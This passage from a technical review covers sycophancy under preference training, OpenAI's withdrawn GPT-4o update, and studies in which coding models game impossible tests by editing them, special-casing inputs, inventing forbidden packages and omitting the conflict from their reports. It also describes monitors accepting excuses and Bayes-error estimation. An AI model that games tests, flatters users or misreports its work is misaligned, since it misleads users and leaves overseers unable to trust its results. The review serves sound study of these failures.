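In the example with a reward gap of 0.85, λ is also 0.85, and the agreement rate stays at 40% for any β. The paper proves that this is the smallest effective correction, meaning that among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also describes a version with one penalty for all prompts, which prevents sycophancy from increasing on average.

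The correction doesn't remove any sycophancy the model had at the start. It also requires a way to detect agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false. The detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it could learn to exploit them, for instance by using selective framing to endorse a claim without saying "yes". Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

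### Experiments on amplification

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement in practice, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an unjustified objection. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and this share was similar across the three models.

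As predicted, increasing N in best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased it on the others. Whether optimization makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts. However, the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response, so the reward models may have partly rewarded an encouraging style rather than agreement itself.

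The same dependence on prompts may explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to what they wanted to hear. It was somewhat sycophantic before that training began, so human ratings at this stage can't have been the only source of the sycophancy.

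In another test, they started with a model instructed to be sycophantic and used the flawed reward model to pick the best of 4,096 responses. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% under an ideal reward model that always scored truthful responses higher. Optimizing the flawed reward reduced sycophancy here, but much less than an accurate reward would have.

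Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the amount of training more directly, but used a language model as the judge instead of people. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on a scoring guide that emphasized it and another on a guide that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copy trained to favor the value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart in all 20 pairs. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

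More training therefore produced more sycophancy when the reward had a built-in bias. The effect was small compared with the 38% rate for a model trained with a neutral guide, and 20 values picked at random produced differences in both directions. The experiment doesn't show that the models had run out of honest ways to earn reward. Calibration barely changed when Sahoo rewarded agreement with wrong answers, so more sycophancy doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration.

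### When raters can't judge accuracy

Noisy ratings might increase sycophancy if raters judge accuracy less reliably than they judge whether a response agrees with the user. Checking accuracy may require expertise, while anyone can see agreement. This argument is an inference from the Bradley-Terry model, not an experimental finding.

Suppose raters who can judge accuracy choose a correction over a mistaken agreement 70% of the time, while raters who can't are influenced mainly by tone and choose the agreeing response 70% of the time. The last column of the table applies the formula from Shapira and colleagues to a model that starts with 40% agreement, using β = 4.

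| Raters who can judge accuracy | Choices that favor agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 2% |
| 80% | 38% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 58% | 71% |
| 0% | 70% | 95% |

As fewer raters can recognize the truth, truth gets less weight in the learned reward, while the weight of agreement stays the same. When fewer than 50% of raters can recognize it, the reward starts to favor sycophancy, so further optimization makes the model more sycophantic.

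General carelessness doesn't have this effect. If every rater can judge accuracy but 60% of all choices are coin flips, then 42% of choices favor agreement, and training still lowers the agreement rate from 40% to 15%. The data would be about as noisy as in the 30% row, with about 58% of choices going to the more popular response in both cases, but training reduces sycophancy in this case and increases it in the other. The height of the noise ceiling therefore isn't enough to tell whether a reward favors agreement.

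Noise could also matter late in training. Once nearly all of a policy's responses look accurate to the raters, greater accuracy no longer raises the reward, but praising the user more warmly still might. This is the closest the sycophancy hypothesis comes to a true ceiling effect, though it is also an inference.

None of these studies varied rater noise and then measured sycophancy in the trained model. The closest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that people choose the truth less reliably when a misconception is harder. But they ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so raters may have believed the harder ones rather than been unsure. A better test would have people rate the same response pairs with and without access to reference material, train a policy on each set of ratings, and compare how the two policies respond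 to false claims as training continues.

### When only one person rates each pair

The Bradley-Terry gap of 0.85 depends on many people rating the pair. If only one person does, the data show a 100% preference for whichever response that person chose, and the best-fitting gap is infinite.

This matters most for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. Let h be how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the starting model. DPO treats τh as the Bradley-Terry gap, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty, and minimizes the log loss. With a single rating, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does for a classifier that has memorized its labels. A stronger penalty doesn't limit the gap, because the policy can always widen it by increasing h.

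Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, developed an alternative called identity preference optimization (IPO). According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that a separately trained reward model has a regularizing effect, and that without it DPO can drift toward always giving the same response. IPO replaces the log loss with

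(h − 1/(2τ))²,

which is lowest at a finite value of h. If τ is 0.25, a single rating pushes h toward 2, making the odds of the chosen response about seven times what they were. If many people rate the pair and split 70 to 30, the pushes in opposite directions partly cancel and h settles at 0.8. DPO would settle at 3.4 with the same ratings and has no limit with only one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

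IPO also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it learns too little from clear differences in quality and too much from slight ones. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both responses could become much less likely while an unrated one becomes more likely.

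IPO limits how strongly a policy favors one response over the other in each pair, but it doesn't remove a bias that raters share. If 70% of the ratings favor agreeing with the user, the average training update does too.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

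OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

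This account fits the theory well. The people who rated the responses had also written the prompts, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be most prone to sycophancy. Selection, like training, favored sycophancy. Users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests were good, although none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded positively.

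It is much weaker evidence about cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI published no comparison showing how sycophantic the model would have been without the thumbs ratings. Memory could have made the model more sycophantic even if the reward had stayed the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points.

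The episode is also weak evidence about noise ceilings. OpenAI didn't report how noisy the thumbs ratings were or whether the model could still have earned better ratings honestly. A reward that favors agreement can make a model more sycophantic whether or not honest improvement is still possible.

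## Tests of released models and public benchmarks

A task with no valid solution has a noise ceiling of zero, so a model can't pass it honestly. Researchers have built sets of such tasks to measure how often released models game a test. Public benchmarks contain similar tasks by accident, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) starts with two coding benchmarks that grade programs by running tests on them. LiveCodeBench contains short programming problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a reported fault in a repository, the set of files that makes up a software project.

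The researchers had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, it changed the expected result of one test, say from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, it added a copy of an existing test with a different expected result, so the same input would have to produce both 2 and 3. Each version had 103 short problems and 349 repository tasks.

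A correct program fails these tests, so a model can pass only by violating the task. To confirm this for the repository tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the project's original fix and on the unfixed code. They discarded any alteration that either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not check the short problems this way because those had no standard solutions.

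The models could read and edit the test files and submit several times, with feedback on which tests had failed. They had instructions not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the conflicting repository tests, while OpenAI's models also wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

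Some of the difference between the two benchmarks may come from the tools. GPT-5 could run commands and edit files in the repository tasks but not in the short problems, and most models cheated more on the short problems when given such tools. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, since among the repository tasks, models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because a model has to understand the code before it can find a way around the test.

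### Instructions and ways to stop

Small changes to the instructions had large effects on some models. The table shows how often models passed the conflicting tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Repository tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Repository tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
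| Option to flag a broken task and stop | Repository tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag a broken task and stop | Repository tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Under the loosest instructions, models had to follow the specification and pass every test. No program could do both, so a pass under those instructions is weak evidence of gaming. But GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the short problems when Zhong and colleagues removed the demand to pass every test.

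The option to stop was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero in all the models tested, but it also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them preserved those scores and reduced cheating mainly in models that cheat by editing the tests.

Across all models, allowing several submissions modestly raised the pass rate, from 80% to 83% on the original repository tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones. A model that keeps receiving reports of failure therefore games the tests somewhat more often, even with no change in its training.

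### Results for models of 2026

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 short coding tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it. The instructions told the model to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but added that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

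| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. When Ozer and Nti added instructions to prioritize the specification, leave any contradictory test failing, and report it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore reflect how models choose between conflicting demands when they haven't been told which matters more.

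Confusion doesn't explain the cheating well, because in 97% of attempts the model identified the conflict in its reasoning. Only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly. A model could defensibly read the instructions as asking it to pass the test, but leaving the user unaware of the conflict is harder to defend. Kimi K3 usually broke the specification and said so, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained what it had done.

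Asking a model how it would behave was a poor substitute for testing it. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the improper shortcut in 200 written workplace dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the coding attempts.

Ozer and Nti also varied the pressure described in the prompt. Telling the three models that cheated in the main experiment that they had failed repeatedly and been criticized raised their cheating rate from 68% to 86%. With a threat of shutdown, the rate was 67%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data. Their planned test, which combined both kinds of pressure, did not find a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.093).

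Other evidence suggests that models game less when they have an acceptable alternative. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models with 360 samples per condition. The gaming rate was 23.6% without safeguards, 15.0% when models could report a defect in the task, 9.7% when they had a written policy against gaming, and 5.3% when they had both.

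### Repositories that cannot be set up

A task can be impossible even without a contradictory test. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked models to set up software that required an unobtainable package, such as one on a private company server. The software's tests could pass only if the model invented a replacement for the package or changed the tests. Matter built a simple agent for the experiment and ran it 16 times per condition with each of two models.

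| Safeguards | Runs with cheating, Qwen3.5-Plus | Runs with cheating, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against gaming | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy, reporting tool and a rule against replacements | 2 | 0 |
| Strict instructions adapted from ImpossibleBench | 3 | 0 |
| Strict instructions and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

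The rates without safeguards are weak evidence of rule-breaking, because nobody had forbidden replacements and programmers often write stand-ins for missing components when testing. A test with SetupX, an existing setup agent, gives stronger evidence because the instructions explicitly banned replacements. Qwen3.5-Plus still invented the package in 15 of 24 runs. In some runs, its reasoning mentioned the ban and then described the replacement as a normal part of the setup.

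It is unclear how much the demand to pass the tests contributed to the cheating. When Matter asked the simple agent only to report whether the tests passed, it still invented the package in all 24 runs. But in Repo2Run, another existing setup agent, the strict instructions and reporting tool worked only after Matter replaced a prompt that stressed passing the tests and removed a reminder of this goal that appeared at every step. Cheating then fell from 13 of 16 runs to none. The main comparisons used only two missing-package scenarios, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

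### What impossible tasks leave open

These experiments measure how willing models are to game a task, but they use contradictory or impossible tasks, while training above a noise ceiling involves noisy labels. An honest model earns nothing on an impossible task, and the obstacle is often visible, whereas with noisy labels it still earns most of the available reward and usually can't tell which labels are wrong. A model that games a test it can see is wrong therefore won't necessarily find and exploit hidden errors in an answer key.

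The experiments also test models after training, so they can't show what caused the behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different companies and differ in training data, rewards and many other respects. The gap between 0% and 86% is therefore weak evidence of how noisy either model's training was.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide part of the missing evidence by controlling the training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, for 50 steps on coding tasks that rewarded gaming. They then tested it on ImpossibleBench, which they had not used in training. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the short problems and increased slightly on the repository tasks. The training therefore taught a habit that carried over to new tasks, which a memorized error in one answer key would not do.

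Khursheed and colleagues also used the hackable tasks to train two copies of the model that they had first taught to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations. One copy then cheated on 52% of the short problems and the other on 13%. Mixing questions about the constitution into the training did not reduce cheating on ImpossibleBench.

For comparison, the same two copies also received ordinary coding training, in which the grader restored the original tests before checking the code. Both copies then cheated less on the repository tasks than before. On the short problems, the copy that reached 52% after training on hackable tasks stayed at 0.5%, while the other rose to 6.4%. Rewarding gaming therefore did far more harm to the first copy than reinforcement learning on code alone, and the difference was smaller for the second.

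The researchers ran the ordinary training only once per copy and never on the original gpt-oss-20b. This training did not reduce every kind of gaming. On a separate set of mostly written tasks with exploitable grading rules, one copy's gaming rate rose from 23% to 30%.

The experiment shows that an exploitable reward can cause gaming on other tasks, but it doesn't test the effect of a ceiling, because the researchers didn't vary how much reward the model could still earn honestly.

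### Benchmarks with tests that are too strict

Public benchmarks contain unintended versions of these problems. Some of their tests reject correct work, which lowers the highest score a model can reach honestly. Others accept wrong work, so a model can score above that limit.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. For instance, some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked features that the task didn't request.

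The flawed share is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could honestly solve all the other tasks but none of these, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best reported score, 80.9%, was below this ceiling, so the total score did not clearly indicate a problem.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some tasks. The models had evidently seen some of the material in training, so leaked answers explain these results better than gaming does.

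OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which might suggest a ceiling of about 70%, roughly ten points below the best score.

That calculation is too simple because some of the broken tasks are easier to pass, since their tests are too weak. Human reviewers marked 34.1% of the benchmark's tasks as broken, and for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks they most often chose weak tests as the problem. Excluding those leaves 24.7% of the benchmark, or about 181 broken tasks, and a ceiling of about 75%. The best model must still have passed at least about 37 of them.

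Some of those passes may be legitimate. A model can satisfy an overly strict test by following the project's naming habits or by making a lucky choice, so the true ceiling is probably above 75%. Other passes may come from copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI's audit doesn't show how much legitimate passes and copying each contributed to the 80.3%.

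Overly strict tests can also go unnoticed because they make a model look weak. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers of a new coding benchmark. Of these, 24 made a checker reject correct work, and two made one accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

### Benchmarks with tests that are too weak

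Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for the opposite error by asking a language model to write code changes that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Rajan counted a task as hackable if one of these changes passed the tests and behaved differently from the project's own fix when a program ran both.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%. The share therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and an audit with an older model can underestimate what a newer one could exploit. The share also depends on how "hackable" is defined. For Sonnet 5.5, the difference appeared on an input described in the task for only 21.8% of the tasks, and some of the other differences may be harmless.

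Comparing the code with the real fix was essential. When Rajan didn't show part of that fix to the attacker, 31% of the attacker's successful "exploits" were the correct solution.

Rajan then checked 134 public sets of benchmark results. Models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because some tasks are very hard to pass by any method, and Sonnet 5.5 couldn't hack those either, so the gap alone is weak evidence of exploitation. A modest difference remained (p = 0.014) in a comparison that allowed for this and used three runs of Sonnet 5.5.

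Weak tests can also let wrong solutions into training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, all from the training set of an open coding agent. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9% to be wrong. This does not show whether such examples teach a model to exploit tests. In Zhang's experiment with small models, training on weak tests did not make exploitation more common.

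*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited leading models' passing solutions on five coding benchmarks. For each one, a language model looked for requirements the solution might have missed and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the model's solution failed it, and a second language model judged that the task required the tested behavior.

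Of 4,487 passing solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. Counting them as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The 34.4% includes honest oversights, so it is not a gaming rate. The audit also did not re-examine solutions that had originally failed, some of which may have been correct, so the lower success rate is not a complete correction.

Estimates of this kind vary widely. Rajan checked 1,344 passing solutions to DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, and a language model judged only 12 of them wrong. The audits used different methods, and neither figure is a settled error rate for the benchmark.

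Recent benchmarks still have grading errors. *Veritas* (2026) found that 27 of 82 audited tasks in Agents' Last Exam accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output, as did 3 of 70 in a related science benchmark. One checker in Agents' Last Exam allowed a model to include wrong genes in a list without losing points.

### Interpreting a score above the ceiling

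Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and auditors judge 200 of them impossible. A model that scores 85% must have passed at least 50 of those 200. Reading its solutions to those tasks is the best way to find out how it passed them.

If the solutions are correct and the model could have derived them from the information it had, the score is legitimate and the auditors set the ceiling too low, perhaps because they overlooked a valid approach or one of the model's inputs.

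A solution is more likely to come from a leaked answer if it contains details that nobody could infer from the task. A developer can check whether the model recalls the original solution from the task's name alone, as OpenAI did, and whether the model's advantage disappears on newly written private tasks. Looking up an answer during the test against instructions is evidence of gaming, but remembering one is not by itself.

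If the solutions pass without doing what the task requires, the tests are flawed and the model may have exploited them. Code that treats the test inputs differently from all others is strong evidence of gaming, while code that misses an untested case may be an honest mistake. A score slightly above the ceiling can also come from picking the highest scorer among many models, since the top score is partly luck.

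A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out any of these problems. If a model solves 600 of the 800 sound tasks and games 150 of the 200 impossible ones, it scores 75%, below the 80% ceiling. A developer who looked only at the total would miss the gaming, but the pass rate on the impossible tasks, also 75%, would reveal it. Measuring that rate requires a list of the impossible tasks, which automatic detection of contradictions can help produce.

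However, it is difficult to judge whether an individual solution involved cheating. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild existing programs. When they had internet access but were told not to cheat, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. Some monitors accepted a plausible excuse, such as a claim that the code had to stay compatible with an older version.

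### Guessing on factual questions

Coding benchmarks provide little evidence about overconfidence. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, is more relevant because it measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model guessed on, out of those it didn't answer correctly.

Leading models differ greatly on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). A month earlier, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

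If two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that about 24% of all answers are wrong, while a rate of 4% means that fewer than 2% are. The model with the higher rate is much more likely to mislead a user, despite equal accuracy.

The spread can't show that noisy training caused the guessing. Right-or-wrong rewards favor guessing even when every answer in the key is correct, and developers may differ in how much they reward "I don't know". The companies' models also differ in many other ways, and even Google's two models have different rates. To identify noise as the cause, researchers would need to train copies of one model with the same reward for abstaining but different amounts of label noise.

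The rate also doesn't measure calibration, which would require recording how confident the model was in each answer.

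## How to estimate the ceiling before training

A developer who wants a realistic target needs to estimate the ceiling before training starts. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified only after the best models had come close to the benchmark's ceiling. Most methods for classifiers estimate the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. The ceiling on accuracy is 100% minus the Bayes error, so a method that underestimates this error will overestimate the ceiling.

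### Averaging the smaller probability

Ishida and colleagues start from p, the probability that an item's label is positive, and average the smaller class probability over all the items:

estimated error floor = average of min(p, 1 − p)

Four patients with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0 have expected error rates of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the error floor is 25% and the accuracy ceiling is 75%.

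A hospital could do this calculation from its doctors' stated probabilities alone, without the patients' records. If those probabilities are exact, the estimate is right on average, and its precision depends only on the number of patients. With 1,000 randomly chosen patients, it falls within 2.1 percentage points of the true floor at least 95% of the time, and with 10,000, within 0.7 points. A variant works when the hospital has probabilities only for the patients who turned out positive, as long as it also knows the overall share of positive patients.

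### Too few raters make the ceiling look too high

Nobody knows the exact probabilities, so researchers often ask several people to label each item and use the share who say "yes". Suppose that each of three raters says "yes" to an item with probability 0.6. The best prediction of a rater's answer is "yes", which is wrong 40% of the time, so the true ceiling is 60%. But the three raters are unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the estimated error floor for the item is then zero. The other 72% of the time, one of the three disagrees with the other two, and the estimated floor is a third. The average estimate is 0.72/3, or 24%, so the ceiling appears to be 76%. A developer who adopted that target would be asking for 16 points more than an honest model can be expected to score.

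The table shows how the average estimate changes with the number of raters.

| Probability of "yes" | True floor | Estimate with 3 raters | 5 raters | 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25.0% | 31.3% | 44.4% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 24.0% | 29.8% | 39.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that vote shares never put the floor too high on average, if the votes follow the same probabilities as the labels. With m raters per item, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/m for clear-cut items, but can shrink as slowly as 1/√m for items near an even split. A dataset of mostly clear-cut items therefore needs fewer raters. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 raters per photograph, the new analysis guarantees that the error in the estimate is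 below 0.28 percentage points, whereas the earlier analysis could guarantee only that it was below 55.7 points.

Ishida and colleagues also offer a way to remove the error entirely. If someone knows which answer is more likely for each item, the developer can measure the share of votes against that answer, even when those votes are the majority. In the example, the share of "no" votes averages 40%, the true floor, even with one rater per item. But this information is seldom available, because anyone who knows the likelier answer for every item already has the best possible classifier.

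### When raters are less certain than the labels

A floor estimated from votes can also be too high. Ushio and colleagues applied the estimator to CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. The task was to sort the photographs into animals and everything else. The estimated floor was higher than the 0.05% error of an existing image model.

Vote shares that follow the same probabilities as the labels can't overestimate the floor on average, so these votes must have followed different ones. The original labels came from searches for full-size photographs of each class, while the later voters saw only 32-by-32-pixel versions. Their votes measured how uncertain people are about tiny pictures, but a model may be able to get more from the same pixels. A habitually overcautious doctor, or a language model that gives inaccurate probabilities, can distort the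 estimate in a similar way.

Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating the probabilities isn't enough to fix the estimate. Suppose half of all items are positive and a good model could separate the two classes perfectly. A rater who gives every item 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated error floor is then 50% instead of zero. More generally, calibrated probabilities that ignore useful information make the estimated floor too high, because they average clearly positive items with clearly negative ones.

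The calibration method therefore has to preserve what the rater knows about how the items differ. Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which assumes only that the rater has ranked the items correctly. It sorts the items from lowest to highest by the rater's probability, then finds the new probabilities that best fit one recorded label per item and never decrease along that order.

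For example, suppose a rater gives five patients probabilities of 55%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, and their results are negative, positive, negative, positive and positive. The second patient is positive and the third is negative, which breaks the rising order, so the method averages their results. The new probabilities are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%, and the estimated floor is 20%, compared with 30% from the rater's original probabilities.

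With only five patients, the new probabilities mostly reflect individual results. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true floor as the number of items grows, but their bound on the error shrinks only with the cube root of that number, so halving the error can take eight times as many items. Random mistakes in the rater's ranking add an error that may remain no matter how many items the developer collects.

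They also applied the method to 32,829 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, using reviewers' average scores as rough probabilities and the decisions as labels. They interpret the floor as the rate at which an ideal reviewer would accept a bad paper or reject a good one. But the calculation uses only scores and decisions, so it measures how well scores predict decisions. Those decisions can be wrong about a paper's quality.

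Researchers have since extended this approach beyond plain accuracy. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) covers errors that differ in seriousness, such as a missed cancer and a false alarm. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) covers measures including AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

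### An interval instead of a number

The choice of estimator matters most when each item has only a few labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* compares several estimators on GoEmotions, where each text had labels from an average of 3.4 people. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the floor was between 25.8% and 39.1%. It was 19.7% when estimated after removing labels attributed to careless raters.

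These differences can reverse the conclusion about a model. Depending on the estimator, the floor was between 38% and 103% of one classifier's error. At 38%, most of the classifier's mistakes are avoidable, while at 103% it already does better than any classifier can be expected to. The paper therefore treats an error clearly below the floor as a warning sign that the floor may be wrong, test labels may have leaked, or the floor and the score may refer to different tests.

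It is easy to estimate the floor for one test and score the model on another without noticing. For example, the floor may describe one random rater's answers while the score uses a majority vote, which a model can match more often. Careless labels count towards the floor if the test labels contain them too, but not if the developer wants to know how often the model can be right about the text itself.

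The paper also recommends estimating the floor from one group of raters and scoring the model against another. If both steps use the same votes, the chance agreements that make the floor too low also affect the test labels.

### Estimates from one label per item

Most datasets have only one label per item. A similar item can then take the place of a second label. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, for two classes and with unlimited data, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has an error rate between

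floor and 2 × floor × (1 − floor).

In the hospital where every patient has an 80% chance of a positive result, copying a look-alike's result is wrong 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A developer who observed only the 32% could conclude that the error floor was between 20% and 32%. The floor is 20% if every patient's result is equally uncertain, and 32% if 64% of patients have a 50% chance of a positive result and the rest have certain results.

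Other methods estimate how much the classes overlap. A kernel density estimator replaces each example with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps for each class. The relative heights at any point give the class probabilities there, and the developer can average the smaller probability as before. A divergence estimator called GHP connects all the examples with the shortest loop-free network of links. Many links between examples of different classes indicate a large overlap, which means a high floor.

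All these methods depend on close neighbours, which get further apart as the number of features grows. Wheat and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data whose true floor they could calculate, running 2,500 simulations for each scenario. The nearest-neighbour method was by far the most accurate overall. It needed at least 1,000 examples per class to keep the range of its errors below five percentage points in 95% of simulations, and 2,500 per class with only four features. Some other estimators became more accurate than the nearest-neighbour method as features were added, but they failed to meet this standard.

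A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so developers usually run the estimators on a smaller set of features extracted by an existing network. This brings similar items closer together, but it can discard information that separates the classes, which raises the error floor. The estimate applies to models that use those features, and a model that uses the original photographs may do better.

### Testing the estimators on real data

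It is hard to check an estimator on real data because nobody knows the true floor. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, solve part of this problem by adding label noise with a known effect. Their method, FeeBee, replaces a share ρ of the labels with classes chosen at random. With C classes, the floor R then becomes

R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R).

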